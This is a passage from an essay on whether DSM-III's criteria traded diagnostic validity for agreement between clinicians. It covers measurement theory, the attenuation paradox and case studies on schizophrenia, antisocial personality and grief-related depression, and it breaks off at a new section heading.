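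Pies and Ruffalo also argue that a diagnosis can be informative even if it doesn't identify a cause. In their example, a patient learns something when her doctor tells her that she is tired because she is depressed, and not because she has a virus. She does, but mostly she learns that the doctor has ruled out a virus. It doesn't follow that "depression" names a single thing that produces her tiredness. Kajanoja and Valtonen make the stronger argument about depression, because its criteria group together very different patients and its boundary with anxiety is unclear.

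Valtonen and Kajanoja also argue that a committee could write criteria for an invented "major loneliness syndrome" and give it a code, but this would not create an illness that causes loneliness. Pies and Ruffalo reply that psychiatrists don't add disorders on a whim, and cite the history of PTSD. Doctors first described returning soldiers' troubles under names such as "combat fatigue". They noticed that the same symptoms kept recurring, and DSM-III recognised the disorder in 1980. Researchers later found evidence of family risk and genetic predisposition, and signs that the disorder occurs across cultures.

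The reply works for PTSD because it cites evidence from outside the criteria. A committee can't make a disorder run in families by giving it a code. By the same standard, a diagnosis that has only criteria and a code has no more evidence of validity than major loneliness syndrome until someone tests it.

It is fairer to say that most DSM-III categories entered the manual without much validating evidence than to say that they were invalid. In Psychiatric Times' *Future DSM Plans Overlook Core Problem of Validity* (2026), Ghaemi and Ruffalo claim that the DSM-III task force expanded 14 valid diagnoses to 292, so that 278, or 95.2%, were invalid. The precision is misleading, because Solomon puts the number of categories in DSM-III at 265 and the St. Louis group described its own 14 sets of criteria as tentative. The claim also treats a lack of evidence as evidence that a diagnosis is false.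 Pies warned against this in his January 2026 article, where he wrote that a diagnosis that nobody has yet fully validated is not invalid for that reason.

### Which diagnoses have good support?

Schizophrenia has some of the best evidence for validity. Family studies put its heritability, the share of variation in risk associated with genetic differences, at 60% or more, compared with about 30% for major depression. In *A Follow-up and Family Study of Schizophrenia*, Guze, Cloninger and colleagues (1983) diagnosed a cross-section of 500 patients at a St. Louis clinic, then diagnosed them again years later without knowing the first diagnosis. Patients who met the criteria for schizophrenia at the start tended to keep the diagnosis for many years. Pies and Ruffalo cite further research in which the diagnosis predicted how patients were doing 13 years later.

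The requirement of a long illness probably inflates these results, but it can't explain the family findings. Course and heredity give the diagnosis of schizophrenia good support. The evidence that it is an illness with a clear boundary is much weaker, because it overlaps genetically with bipolar disorder and patients' relatives have a broader spectrum of conditions. There is also no laboratory test for it. Doctors disagree about who has it, as the written cases in Boberg and colleagues' study showed, so a prediction that holds for carefully diagnosed research patients may not hold for everyone who receives the diagnosis.

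With bipolar disorder, too, one can have strong evidence that the illness exists and still doubt the criteria for it. Pies and Ruffalo cite a review in which bipolar disorder that began early in life usually persisted into adulthood. They also describe patients whose lives improved greatly on lithium, although clinical anecdotes are weak evidence that a treatment is specific. Ghaemi and Ruffalo also consider the illness valid, but not with the boundaries the DSM gives it. They think manic-depressive illness varies by degree, and that DSM committees were wrong to separate bipolar disorder from major depression.

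The defenders also agree on OCD. Pies counts it as well validated by Robins and Guze's criteria, and Ghaemi and Ruffalo report reasonably consistent findings on its course, outcome and genetics. The separate compulsive group in the genetic model fits this view. Ghaemi and Ruffalo also list borderline personality disorder, which Pies does not, and they complain that its criteria have hardly changed since 1980. The diagnosis seems to predict the course of patients' lives fairly well, even though patients can qualify for it in many different ways.

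Major depression and generalised anxiety disorder have much less support as two distinct illnesses. Both diagnoses describe real and often severe suffering, and patients who receive either one need help. But evidence from symptoms, genes and treatment gives little reason to think that the boundary between them reflects a natural division. The evidence is better for the broader group that includes both.

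By Kendell and Jablensky's standard, very few diagnoses are valid, and most of those are conditions that doctors define by a physical abnormality, such as Huntington's disease and other causes of dementia or intellectual disability. If we ask only whether a diagnosis predicts something beyond its own criteria, schizophrenia, bipolar disorder and OCD pass, and several others arguably do too. For many of the remaining diagnoses, researchers haven't collected enough evidence to tell.

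## Can a rule raise agreement and lower validity?

Critics of DSM-III claim that psychiatry gave up validity to get agreement. This is possible only if a rule can make clinicians agree more while making their diagnoses less valid. That sounds odd, since Spitzer and Fleiss wanted agreement because they thought unreliable diagnoses could not be valid.

*DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II* uses fever as an example of a sign that clinicians can assess reliably but that doesn't, on its own, identify people with the same disease. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose 100 of a hospital's 200 patients have influenza. Doctors judge each patient by the cough, the aches, how suddenly the illness began and whether anyone else at home is sick. Each doctor correctly classifies 85% of the patients who have influenza and 85% of those who don't. If two doctors err independently,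 they agree on 74.5% of patients, for a kappa of 0.49.

The hospital then tells its doctors to diagnose influenza in anyone with a temperature above 38°C. Seventy of the influenza patients have a fever, but so do 30 of the others. With good thermometers, the doctors now agree on almost every patient and kappa is close to 1, but they are right about only 70% of patients.

The example shows that high reliability doesn't guarantee validity, and that raising reliability can reduce validity. Low reliability also limits validity. The standard theory of measurement error shows how these three claims fit together, though people often confuse them or think they conflict.

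### How error limits validity

Suppose clinicians rate the severity of patients' depression from 0 to 100. Classical test theory, which psychologists have used for about a century, treats each rating as the sum of two parts:

rating = true score + error

The name "true score" is misleading. It means the average rating a patient would get from an endless series of clinicians using the same method, so a bad method produces bad true scores. The error is whatever is peculiar to one clinician on one occasion. Reliability is the share of the variance in ratings, meaning their spread across patients, that comes from differences in true scores:

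reliability = variance of true scores / variance of ratings

Validity can be expressed as the correlation between the ratings and the construct, which here is how depressed the patients really are. A correlation of 1 means the two rise together in a perfect straight line, and 0 means they have no straight-line relationship.

If the errors are unrelated to the construct, they make the ratings more spread out without making them track depression any better. The covariance of the ratings with the construct, which measures how far the two vary together, is then the same as the covariance of the true scores with the construct. To get a correlation, we divide by the two standard deviations (SD), which are the square roots of the variances:

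validity = covariance of true scores and construct / (SD of ratings × SD of construct)

Multiplying the top and bottom by the standard deviation of the true scores splits this into two factors:

validity = correlation of true scores with construct × √reliability

The first factor depends on what the method measures, and the second on how consistently clinicians apply it. Since a correlation can't exceed 1, validity can't exceed the square root of reliability. A method with a reliability of 0.50 can have a validity of at most 0.71.

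This limit is fairly loose. If we treat the kappa of 0.28 for major depression in the DSM-5 trials as a reliability coefficient, the diagnosis could still have a validity of up to 0.53.

Even a loose limit can matter a lot in practice. According to *Clarifying the reliability paradox*, a test that correctly identifies at least 80% of patients and 80% of healthy people must show a difference of at least 1.66 standard deviations between the two groups. Researchers call a difference of 0.8 large. If the test's reliability within each group is 0.50, the observed difference will be only 71% of the real one, so the real difference would have to be about 2.35 standard deviations.

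The formula assumes that clinicians' errors are unrelated to the construct. This would be false if, for example, clinicians missed more symptoms in severely depressed patients because those patients talk less. Researchers who estimate reliability from agreement must also assume that one clinician's errors are unrelated to another's. A correlation measures only how closely the ratings follow a straight line. Lord (1952) showed in *A Theory of Test Scores* that the relationship between a test score and the underlying trait depends on the difficulty of the items and the correlations between them.

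The formula also assumes that researchers can measure the construct without error. In psychiatry they have to use validators, such as how patients fare over the following years, and they measure these imperfectly. Error in the validator multiplies the observed correlation by the square root of the validator's reliability, so a reliability of 0.70 shrinks every correlation by about 16%. Because the shrinkage is the same for every method, it doesn't change which one looks best. *Disattenuating Correlation Coefficients* tabulates corrections for this, using a method that goes back to the psychologist Charles Spearman in 1904.

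### A checklist compared with a broad judgment

Suppose that clinicians who rate depression by broad judgment have a reliability of only 0.50, but their true scores correlate 0.90 with the construct. Individual ratings are erratic, but their average tracks the construct closely. A new checklist raises reliability to 0.80, partly by concentrating on sleep, weight and other things that are easy to establish, but its true scores correlate only 0.60 with the construct. These numbers, like those for influenza, are invented.

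- Broad judgment: 0.90 × √0.50 = 0.64
- Checklist: 0.60 × √0.80 = 0.54

Clinicians agree much more when they use the checklist, but their ratings are less valid. The checklist would be more valid than broad judgment only if its true scores correlated more than about 0.71 with the construct, since 0.71 × √0.80 is about 0.64, which is the validity of broad judgment.

The extra agreement is mostly about something other than depression. Squaring the correlations gives the share of variance each source contributes. With broad judgment, about 40% of the variance in ratings reflects depression, 10% reflects other things clinicians consistently respond to, and 50% is error. With the checklist, about 29% reflects depression, 51% reflects other consistent influences, and 20% is error. A reliability study can't separate the first two sources, because both make clinicians agree.

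A checklist doesn't have to narrow the construct. If clinicians had been giving too much weight to a favourite theory, a good list could direct them to better evidence and raise both reliability and the true-score correlation. Validity rises or falls depending on how much coverage the rule loses compared with how much reliability it gains. In this example, reliability rises by 60%, so the true-score correlation can fall by about 21% before validity falls.

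When the gain in reliability is smaller, a much smaller loss elsewhere can cancel it. The mean kappa was 0.52 in the 1974 re-analysis and 0.61 among the patients in the 1992 study. If a new set of criteria raised reliability only from the first figure to the second, a fall of about 8% in the true-score correlation would cancel the benefit. Whether DSM-III's criteria were a net improvement therefore depends partly on how much they raised agreement.

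### Averaging several judgments

Clinicians can also become more reliable without changing what they judge. If several of them rate each patient independently, one may be too harsh and another too lenient, and averaging cancels some of these errors. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of an average of n ratings, where r is the reliability of a single rating:

reliability of the average = n × r / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

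Four broad judgments with a reliability of 0.50 each have a combined reliability of 2 / 2.5, or 0.80, the same as the checklist. But the true-score correlation stays at 0.90, so validity rises to about 0.80.

| | Reliability | True-score correlation | Validity |
|---|---|---|---|
| One broad judgment | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.64 |
| One checklist rating | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| Average of four broad judgments | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
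| Average of four checklist ratings | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.58 |

Averaging across raters does little to improve the checklist's validity, because little rater error remains. Even with unlimited raters, its validity could not exceed 0.60, which is lower than that of a single broad judgment.

A majority vote does the same for yes-or-no diagnoses. In the influenza example, if three doctors are each right 85% of the time and make their mistakes independently, their majority vote would be right about 94% of the time. The majority vote of three doctors with thermometers would still be right for only 70% of patients.

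Few clinics can afford to have four psychiatrists assess every patient and average their judgments, whereas a checklist costs little to use once written. Averaging is more practical in research, or wherever one judgment takes minutes rather than an hour.

Averaging also doesn't remove errors that the raters share. Suppose four clinicians trained under the same teacher and all mistake tiredness for depression. Each repeats the mistake with the same patients, so it becomes part of the true score and stays in the average. If the shared bias lowers the true-score correlation from 0.90 to 0.60, the average of four broad judgments has a validity of only 0.54, no better than one checklist rating. The average would still have a reliability of 0.80, so its reliability would not reveal the bias.

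Clinicians with different training can therefore be more useful together even though they agree less. In the original example, about 10% of the variance in broad judgments came from the clinicians' shared responses to things other than depression. Suppose those responses were habits learned from one teacher, and we replace the group with four clinicians from different schools, whose habits are equally strong but unrelated. Reliability falls from 0.50 to about 0.41 because the clinicians no longer share a bias. The validity of a single judgment stays at 0.64, but the validity of the average rises from about 0.80 to 0.86 because the habits now partly cancel.

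Some shared biases don't lower a correlation. The bathroom scale that always reads ten pounds too heavy would have a perfect validity of 1 by this measure, because it still puts everyone in the right order. This error matters when a decision depends on a fixed threshold. If every clinician counts one symptom too many, the ranking of patients stays the same, but some patients with four symptoms will receive a diagnosis that requires five.

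### The attenuation paradox

Reliability can also become too high within a single test. The psychologist Jane Loevinger named this problem the "attenuation paradox" in 1954. *What is The Attenuation Paradox?* (Engelhard, 1993) traces it to a 1945 paper by Harold Gulliksen and a fuller analysis by Ledyard Tucker in 1946.

Suppose a test has 100 equally difficult questions that all measure one ability. If the questions are somewhat unreliable, someone slightly above the required level might get 60 right, and someone far above it might get 95. The randomness in individual answers lets the total reflect how able each person is. If every question were perfectly reliable, anyone above the level would answer all 100 correctly and anyone below it would answer none, so the test could no longer distinguish a good candidate from an outstanding one.

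If ability follows a bell curve and half the candidates pass, these all-or-nothing scores correlate about 0.80 with ability, even though the test has a perfect reliability of 1. This is consistent with the formula because the true scores have become a poor record of ability. Tucker (1946), in *Maximum validity of a test with equivalent items*, calculated that a 100-item test is most valid when the correlation between its items is below 0.3.

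In *Some Perspectives on "The Attenuation Paradox in Test Theory"* (1954), Frederic Lord objected that an ordinary correlation is the wrong measure because the relationship between score and ability is curved. With a more suitable measure, the paradox still occurred, but over a smaller range. Lord thought that people greatly exaggerated how often it arose in real tests of achievement and aptitude. Engelhard's *Reactions to the Attenuation Paradox* quotes Tucker's own advice that "It is safer for the reliabilities to be too high."

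The loss of gradations also matters less for a diagnosis than for a severity score. Lord noted that an examiner who only wants to separate successful from unsuccessful candidates needs a test concentrated at one level of difficulty. If a clinician only has to decide whether a patient is ill enough to treat, and every question sorts patients correctly at that point, two scores are enough. The same questions could not detect a small improvement in a severely ill patient.

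Later authors use the same name for a different problem that is more relevant to diagnostic criteria. Tucker's questions all measured the same ability, but most psychological constructs have several parts. If test writers keep only the questions that correlate strongly with each other, they may have many questions about one part and none about the rest. A depression scale of nine questions about sleep would be very consistent but would miss patients who sleep well and feel hopeless.

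*The Road to Hell Is Paved With Good Intentions* (Steger, Jankowsky and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this with a test of health knowledge. The study started with 241 questions and the answers of 520 quiz app users. An algorithm then built three 75-question tests, choosing questions for consistency with each other in the first, for broad coverage of the subject in the second, and for a balance of the two in the third.

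In the most consistent test, 12 of the 15 questions about healthy behaviour concerned nutrition, and several had "vitamin C" as the answer. None concerned personal hygiene or the effects of drugs, though the broad test covered both. On a 0-to-1 measure of overall consistency, the consistent test scored 0.69 and the broad one 0.38. The balanced test scored 0.63, so the researchers could recover some breadth while losing little consistency, but most of its questions about healthy behaviour were still about nutrition.

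The experiment shows that choosing questions for consistency can narrow a test. It doesn't show that the narrower test was worse at predicting anything, because the researchers had no data on the participants' health. If nutrition mattered most for staying healthy, the narrower test might have predicted health better.

Consistency between questions is also different from agreement between clinicians, because a checklist can cover many unrelated symptoms and still produce excellent agreement if each is easy to recognise. When a committee drops a feature because clinicians disagree about it, as the St. Louis group did with lack of guilt in antisocial personality disorder, the remaining features may be easier to judge but cover less of the construct.

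In 1978, before DSM-III appeared, Carey and Gottesman warned in *Reliability and validity in binary ratings* that trying to improve psychiatric diagnoses only by making them more reliable risked the attenuation paradox, in which further gains in reliability make the diagnoses less valid.

### When a low kappa is misleading

Carey and Gottesman also argued that for binary ratings, such as schizophrenia or not schizophrenia, a low reliability figure doesn't always imply poor validity. One reason they gave was the effect of base rates.

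Suppose two clinicians each correctly identify 90% of people with a disorder and 90% of people without it, and make their mistakes independently. They assess 1,000 people at a specialist clinic, where half have the disorder, and 1,000 people in the community, where 5% do.

| | Specialist clinic | Community |
|---|---|---|
| People with the disorder | 500 | 50 |
| Both clinicians say yes | 410 | 50 |
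| Both clinicians say no | 410 | 770 |
| Only one says yes | 180 | 180 |
| Kappa | 0.64 | 0.25 |
| Correct diagnoses by each clinician | 90% | 90% |
| Share of each clinician's positive diagnoses that are correct | 90% | 32% |

The clinic result shows that the clinicians can recognise the disorder and that its definition is useful. They are just as skilled in the community, but so many people there are healthy that even a 10% error rate gives each clinician 95 false positives, against 45 correct diagnoses. A researcher who saw only the community result might wrongly blame the clinicians or the definition.

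The low kappa is still a reason for caution. Someone who receives a positive diagnosis in the community probably doesn't have the disorder, so these clinicians shouldn't start treatment based on one interview. But their judgments could be useful for choosing whom to examine again.

The example also assumes that clinicians are equally accurate in both settings, and real data can differ. In *Measuring Diagnostic Agreement*, Langenbucher, Labouvie and Morgenstern (1996) interviewed 370 people with drug or alcohol problems and diagnosed each by both the DSM-III and the DSM-IV rules for dependence. The study measured agreement between two sets of rules rather than two clinicians, but the statistics work in much the same way.

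For opiates, kappa between the two manuals was 0.90 in the whole sample, where about one person in six was dependent. It fell to 0.73 among people who met at least one criterion for opiate dependence, although about 70% of them were dependent. The whole sample included many people who had hardly touched opiates and were easy to rule out under either manual. Once the researchers removed these easy cases, diagnoses under the two manuals differed more often. High agreement in a broad sample may therefore show only that a rule can exclude people who are obviously well.

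Langenbucher and his co-authors also cite Carey and Gottesman's view that a reliability figure isn't meaningful if two raters diagnose the disorder at different rates. Such raters may have different ideas of what the disorder is, like the American and British psychiatrists who watched the same videotapes. A kappa comparing the two groups would combine their careless mistakes with their disagreement about the meaning of "schizophrenia". A written rule can settle that disagreement by making everyone use one definition, but showing which definition is better requires evidence about the patients.

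## Did DSM-III give up validity for agreement?

In 1984, the *American Journal of Psychiatry* published a debate about DSM-III. Klerman and Spitzer defended the manual. The critics were George Vaillant, who had followed a group of men through adulthood, and Robert Michels, a psychoanalyst. Both critics accepted, as Kirk and Kutchins note, that DSM-III had made diagnosis more reliable, but they objected to what psychiatry had lost in the process.

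### The 1984 debate

*Nosologomania* (Ghaemi, 2009) quotes Klerman, who praised DSM-III for defining disorders by what clinicians could observe rather than by presumed causes. He called this "a strategic mode of dealing with the frustrating reality" that psychiatrists had little evidence about the causes of most disorders they treated. Psychiatrists of every school could use such definitions, and researchers could look for a cause without first assuming one. Klerman also said that no other medical specialty had ever tested the reliability of its nomenclature. He expected evidence, rather than rival camps, to decide what changed in DSM-IV.

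Some psychiatrists felt that a checklist missed the person. He replied that no diagnostic system can include everything that matters about a patient, and that diagnosis is only one of the things a clinician considers. On this view, researchers study disorders, but clinicians treat individuals and can still consider features that the criteria omit. Ghaemi thinks that in practice doctors have often listed symptoms, made a diagnosis and prescribed a drug without considering much else.

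Spitzer held that reliability had to come first. But according to Ghaemi and Ruffalo's column on validators in Psychiatric Times, his allies at Washington University in St. Louis insisted during the drafting of DSM-III that reliability without validity was meaningless.

According to Mayes and Horwitz, Vaillant and other critics objected that DSM-III was parochial, reductionist, overly simplistic and "adynamic". "Adynamic" meant that it ignored the unconscious conflicts, and the defences against them, that psychoanalysts thought produced the symptoms. But psychoanalysts had no agreed account of these to put in a manual. Five researchers working within 30 miles of San Francisco, including Vaillant, had each developed an influential list of defences, and all five lists were different. DSM-IV included a glossary of defences once researchers had settled on one.

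Michels argued more generally that psychiatrists had to decide whether their field consisted of "that which we can describe precisely or that which we believe to be relevant", and that DSM-III put precision first. He said that if psychiatrists had followed the same policy in 1850, they would not have had the concept of schizophrenia by 1950, because its first versions were too unreliable.

The history only partly supports Michels. Kraepelin separated schizophrenia from manic-depressive illness largely by how patients fared over the years, which other doctors could check. But Michels was right that requiring immediate agreement can eliminate a promising idea before anyone has learned to define it.

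To show that Spitzer's DSM-III task force gave up validity for agreement, a critic needs evidence that the criteria left out something informative, that the task force left it out to make clinicians agree, and that diagnoses became worse without it. The most controversial omission at the time does not meet these conditions. The task force wanted to delete "neurosis", the psychoanalysts' term for inner conflict that produces symptoms. The American Psychiatric Association's trustees might have rejected the whole manual over this, so the task force restored the word in parentheses after the names of some disorders.

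Psychoanalysts believed that nearly everyone had some degree of neurosis. The psychologist Theodore Millon, a member of the task force, pointed out that a neurotic conflict everyone has can't distinguish one disorder from another. Dropping the concept would therefore sacrifice little diagnostic validity, whatever its value in therapy. The dispute was also partly about money. Spitzer and several colleagues suspected that analysts feared losing insurance payments for long-term therapy, and some of the manual's designers later acknowledged that insurers' needs had also strongly influenced its structure.

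### Antisocial personality disorder

The critics have a much stronger case with antisocial personality disorder. Psychiatrists had long used the word "psychopath" for someone who is callous and manipulative and feels no guilt. The DSM-II entry for antisocial personality was close to this idea, describing people who were selfish and callous and could not feel guilt or learn from punishment. DSM-III replaced that description with criteria based on conduct, which did not include lack of remorse. The diagnosis required several kinds of misbehaviour before the age of 15, such as truancy or running away, and several signs of irresponsible or unlawful behaviour as an adult, such as failing to keep a job or being arrested repeatedly.

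We know unusually well why this happened, because antisocial personality disorder is one of only three St. Louis group diagnoses for which *The Development of the Feighner Criteria* could trace the original list and the reasons for many of the changes. The group had worried that clinicians could not judge lack of guilt reliably, and DSM-III inherited its approach, so a central feature was removed for the sake of agreement.

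The psychologist Robert Hare, who developed the standard measure of psychopathy, argued that the resulting diagnosis had good reliability but doubtful validity. The rule includes people who break the law for very different reasons. One man may steal because he is addicted to heroin, another because all his friends do, and a third because he doesn't care whom he hurts. The rule can also miss a callous person who has never been arrested and has always held a job.

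Prison studies have commonly found that about half of male inmates or more meet the criteria for antisocial personality disorder, while perhaps a quarter or fewer reach the usual threshold for psychopathy. Hare put the ratio of the first group to the second at two or three to one. Suppose that a prison has 1,000 inmates, of whom 600 have the disorder and 200 are psychopaths. Even if every psychopath also has the disorder, 400 of the 600 people with the diagnosis, or two-thirds, are not psychopaths.

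The gap doesn't by itself show that Hare's concept is the better one. His checklist has 20 items, each scored 0, 1 or 2, and the usual threshold is 30 out of 40. A lower threshold would classify more people as psychopaths and narrow the gap. If we judge antisocial personality disorder by how well it identifies psychopaths, we assume that psychopathy is what the diagnosis should capture.

External evidence is mixed. Scores on Hare's checklist predict violence and reoffending moderately well, but the items about impulsive and antisocial behaviour usually predict them better than the items about callousness and charm. A parole board concerned only with who will reoffend may therefore lose little accuracy by counting acts. The callous traits are more informative about emotion. In laboratory experiments, most people startle more strongly at a sudden noise while looking at an unpleasant picture,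 but offenders with pronounced psychopathic traits tend not to. Offenders who have only a long record of antisocial acts do not reliably differ from most people in this way. Recruiting everyone who meets the DSM-III criteria would therefore be a poor way to study the cause of callousness.

*Advancing DSM*, a review of a book on the manual's problems, argues that the validity of a diagnosis depends on its purpose. Diagnosing antisocial personality disorder by counting acts made the diagnosis only a little less valid for predicting crime, but much less valid for understanding personality.

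Agreement apparently did not require this sacrifice. In research, two trained raters who score Hare's checklist from a long interview and the prisoner's files usually agree closely, even on traits such as lack of remorse. Hare also reported that in a field trial for DSM-IV, raters judged most of the personality traits as reliably as the specific acts in the existing criteria. Defining the trait carefully and training people to rate it would have been a better response to unreliable judgments of guilt.

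This is easier to see now than in 1972, when the St. Louis group published its criteria and Hare's checklist did not exist. The checklist also needs several hours and good records, which ordinary clinics may lack. And agreement falls when raters have a stake in the result. In American court cases, experts hired by the prosecution have tended to give the same offender higher psychopathy scores than experts hired by the defence. The St. Louis group was wrong to think that nobody could rate remorse reliably, but a psychiatrist with half an hour and no files may still struggle to do so.

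DSM-III-R added lack of remorse to the adult criteria for antisocial personality disorder in 1987. DSM-IV listed it as one of seven features and required at least three, so a person who felt deep remorse could still receive the diagnosis.

### Schizophrenia

DSM-III made the definition of schizophrenia much narrower and gave most weight to symptoms that are relatively easy to name. These two changes affected validity differently.

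American psychiatrists had been diagnosing schizophrenia very broadly. The historian Hannah Decker, writing in Psychiatric Times, counts 10 schizophrenia diagnoses in DSM-II. Ghaemi reports that in the US-UK project, hospital psychiatrists diagnosed schizophrenia in 65% of the New York patients and 34% of the London ones. When the researchers rediagnosed the same patients using a standard interview, the figures were 32% and 26%.

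By this standard, 53% of the New York schizophrenia diagnoses were wrong, and 71% of those misdiagnosed patients had a mood disorder instead. So nearly four in ten of the New York patients diagnosed with schizophrenia had depression or mania. London psychiatrists made the same kind of mistake less often, but 36.5% of their schizophrenia diagnoses were still wrong.

The psychiatrist Barney Carroll argued, in e-mails that the blog 1boringoldman reposted, that the Americans "were not just unreliable – they were wrong." In his view, psychiatrists elsewhere had generally agreed on how to tell schizophrenia from mood disorders, and DSM-III brought the Americans back into line. If he is right, DSM-III's narrower definition of schizophrenia improved both agreement and validity. But calling the Americans wrong assumes that the standard interview was right, and it would naturally fit London practice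 better because British psychiatrists had developed it.

The mistakes seemed to matter for treatment as well. By the 1970s, psychiatrists believed that lithium worked specifically for mania and antipsychotic drugs specifically for schizophrenia. A misdiagnosed manic patient might never have received lithium. Ghaemi notes that the drugs later turned out to be much less specific, so distinguishing the two illnesses had less practical benefit than it first appeared.

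The new definition also required at least six months of illness. Clinicians can apply this rule consistently because they can usually agree on roughly when a patient became ill. In the early 1980s, John Helzer, Robert Kendell and Ian Brockington compared several definitions of schizophrenia using patients whose later course they knew. They found that the six-month requirement made outcomes easier to predict.

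Part of this success is circular, because the rule excludes everyone who recovers within six months. The prediction is still useful to a family that wants to know whether a son who has been ill for six months is likely to stay ill. But it doesn't show that schizophrenia is a distinct illness, because a long duration would probably predict a poor outcome in other disorders too. A better test compares people with schizophrenia to people who have had another psychosis for just as long. If those with schizophrenia still do worse, their symptoms help predict the outcome beyond what duration alone predicts.

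The critics think psychiatry lost most in how it describes symptoms. Nancy Andreasen, who had sat on Spitzer's original task force, argued in 2007 that American psychiatry had nearly stopped practising phenomenology, the careful description of what patients experience. She wrote that the task force had intended the criteria as the minimum for a diagnosis, but teachers and students came to treat them as a full account of each illness. *Rethinking psychiatric symptoms* quotes her complaint that the manual became "universally and uncritically accepted as the ultimate authority on psychopathology and diagnosis". *Towards a genuinely medical model for psychiatric nosology* reports a similar worry among teachers, who find that students neglect important features of patients' experience because they take the diagnoses too literally.

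Andreasen's criticism is mostly about how people used the criteria. A resident who knows only the checklist may not ask about anything else, though nothing in the checklist prevents further questions. If she is right, clinicians lost a skill, and their diagnoses could have become less informative even though the definitions stayed the same.

She also objected to the definition. The first symptom in DSM-III's list, which INHN's *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of the American Psychiatric Association* reproduces, is bizarre delusions, such as a belief that someone else is controlling one's body or inserting thoughts into one's mind. Eugen Bleuler, who coined the word "schizophrenia", thought delusions were secondary and the basic signs were subtler, such as disconnected thinking, flattened emotion and withdrawal from other people. These signs shade into ordinary behaviour, so one psychiatrist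 may see flattened emotion where another sees shyness. A patient's belief that a neighbour is broadcasting his thoughts is easier to recognise as a symptom.

DSM-III gave Bleuler's signs less weight, partly because psychiatrists doubted that they could agree on them. Andreasen then developed rating scales for disordered thought and for "negative" symptoms, such as flat emotion and lack of motivation, and found that trained clinicians could use them reliably. In 1994, DSM-IV added negative symptoms to the list. As with remorse, more careful definitions made it possible to agree on something that psychiatrists had considered too vague.

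The Danish psychiatrist Josef Parnas thinks the loss is more fundamental, because he believes the core of schizophrenia is a change in a person's basic sense of self, which often begins years before any delusions. The DSM has no criterion for the experiences that can come with this change, such as a patient's feeling that his thoughts don't quite belong to him, or that he must work out by reasoning how to behave in situations where other people simply act.

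In 2005, Parnas and his colleagues published an interview for assessing these experiences. Trained interviewers agree well when they use it, and several studies have found the experiences much more often in schizophrenia and related conditions than in bipolar disorder. The experiences also help predict which troubled young people will develop psychosis. This is promising outside evidence, although much of it comes from a few research groups whose interviewers train intensively. Because the interview came out 25 years after DSM-III, the task force could not have given it up, and psychiatry's loss in this case was mostly a missed chance to improve.

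DSM-III's rule about bizarre delusions shows that a definition can look precise and still produce disagreement. The philosopher and psychiatrist Karl Jaspers had suggested that psychiatrists recognise the delusions of schizophrenia partly because they cannot empathise with them or see how they developed. To increase agreement, DSM-III replaced this subjective judgment with a definition that required the content to be "patently absurd" and have no possible basis in fact. Later studies found that psychiatrists often disagreed about which delusions met the definition, and DSM-5 ended the special status of bizarre delusions.

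### Depression after a loss

DSM-II described depressive neurosis as an excessive reaction to an inner conflict or to an identifiable event, such as the loss of a loved person. To apply this, a psychiatrist had to decide how much sadness the event would justify. DSM-III did not require this judgment. A patient with enough symptoms for two weeks had a major depressive episode, and the only common misfortune that could rule out the diagnosis was the death of someone close.

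Allan Horwitz, who co-wrote the history of DSM-III, and Jerome Wakefield, a philosopher and social worker, attacked this rule in *The Loss of Sadness* (2007). Suppose a woman's husband leaves her and she loses her home in the same month. For three weeks she is miserable, sleeps badly, has no appetite, can't concentrate and is always tired. These five symptoms meet the criteria. Horwitz and Wakefield would say nothing in her mind has gone wrong. People evolved to respond to serious losses with sadness, and hers will probably lift when her circumstances improve.

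Horwitz and Wakefield argue that context was left out of DSM-III's depression criteria largely to make diagnosis more reliable. Two psychiatrists can agree on which symptoms a patient has even if they disagree about how sad a divorce should make someone. But the omission also followed from the decision to leave out theory. Mayes and Horwitz quote a committee statement that causes should play a role in classification only when they are clearly known. The same committee said that it preferred definitions that missed some cases to definitions that included people without a disorder. If Horwitz and Wakefield are right, the depression criteria went against that preference by including such people.

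The problem is worse outside the clinic. By the time most people consult a psychiatrist, they or someone close to them have decided that their sadness is more than they can cope with. Household survey interviewers apply the same checklist to everyone, including people in the second week after a layoff.

The exception for bereavement is one way to test the argument. DSM-IV did not count a person with enough symptoms as having major depression if a loved one had died within the past two months, unless the person had especially severe symptoms, such as thoughts of suicide or a preoccupation with worthlessness. It is hard to see why grief deserved this exception but divorce or the loss of a job did not.

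Wakefield and his colleagues used data from a large American survey to compare depressive episodes that followed a death with episodes that followed other losses, and found them very similar. Kenneth Kendler, Sidney Zisook and a colleague made much the same comparison in a sample of twins and also found many more similarities than differences. But Wakefield's group wanted to extend the exception to other losses, while Kendler and Zisook wanted to abolish it.

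The finding is compatible with both conclusions. If grief and a reaction to divorce are alike, we should classify them the same way to be consistent, but we could do that by counting both as disorders or neither. To decide, we need to know how either group compares with people whose depression followed no loss, and with people who have never been depressed.

Several later studies made this comparison and found that people whose only depressive episode had been a brief, relatively mild one after a death were much less likely to become depressed again than other people with a history of major depression. Their risk was close to that of people who had never been depressed. This is good evidence for the exception, because the excluded episodes predicted a different outcome from the included ones.

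Zisook, Kendler and other supporters of the change replied that the exception applied only to short episodes without the most worrying symptoms, and that people with such mild episodes might do well whatever the cause. They also warned that the exception could lead doctors to dismiss a widow's serious depression as normal grief, leaving her untreated and at risk of suicide. A death can trigger depression in someone who has had several episodes before.

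The reply is strong on safety but weaker on validity. If short, mild episodes have a good outlook after any loss, the evidence favours excluding more people rather than including the bereaved. The risk of missing suicidal patients was also smaller than it sounds, because the DSM-IV exception did not apply to people with suicidal thoughts. A hurried doctor might still overlook that limit.

In 2013, DSM-5 replaced the exception with a note on using clinical judgment, informed by the patient's history and culture, to decide whether a reaction to a loss is also a depressive episode. This brought back the judgment that DSM-III had tried to avoid, without a rule for making it. The evidence on brief grief reactions suggests that the criteria include some people whose sadness has little in common with recurrent depression. It does not yet show that clinicians could identify these people by judging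 whether a reaction was proportionate, because the studies identified them by duration and severity.

Carroll thought that DSM-III had lost a different distinction. He wrote that psychiatrists outside the United States could tell melancholic depression from reactive depression with generally good agreement. DSM-III combined most of these patients under major depression. Carroll recalled publicly confronting Klerman in 1979 and predicting that such a broad category would undermine research. This case is weaker than that of grief. DSM-III kept melancholia as a subtype, and Lorenzo-Luaces and colleagues found that patients with melancholia had as many different symptom profiles as others, which gives little reason to think that it is a more uniform illness. And if psychiatrists already agreed on the distinction, a wish for agreement can't explain why DSM-III dropped it.

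### Were the criteria only a first step?

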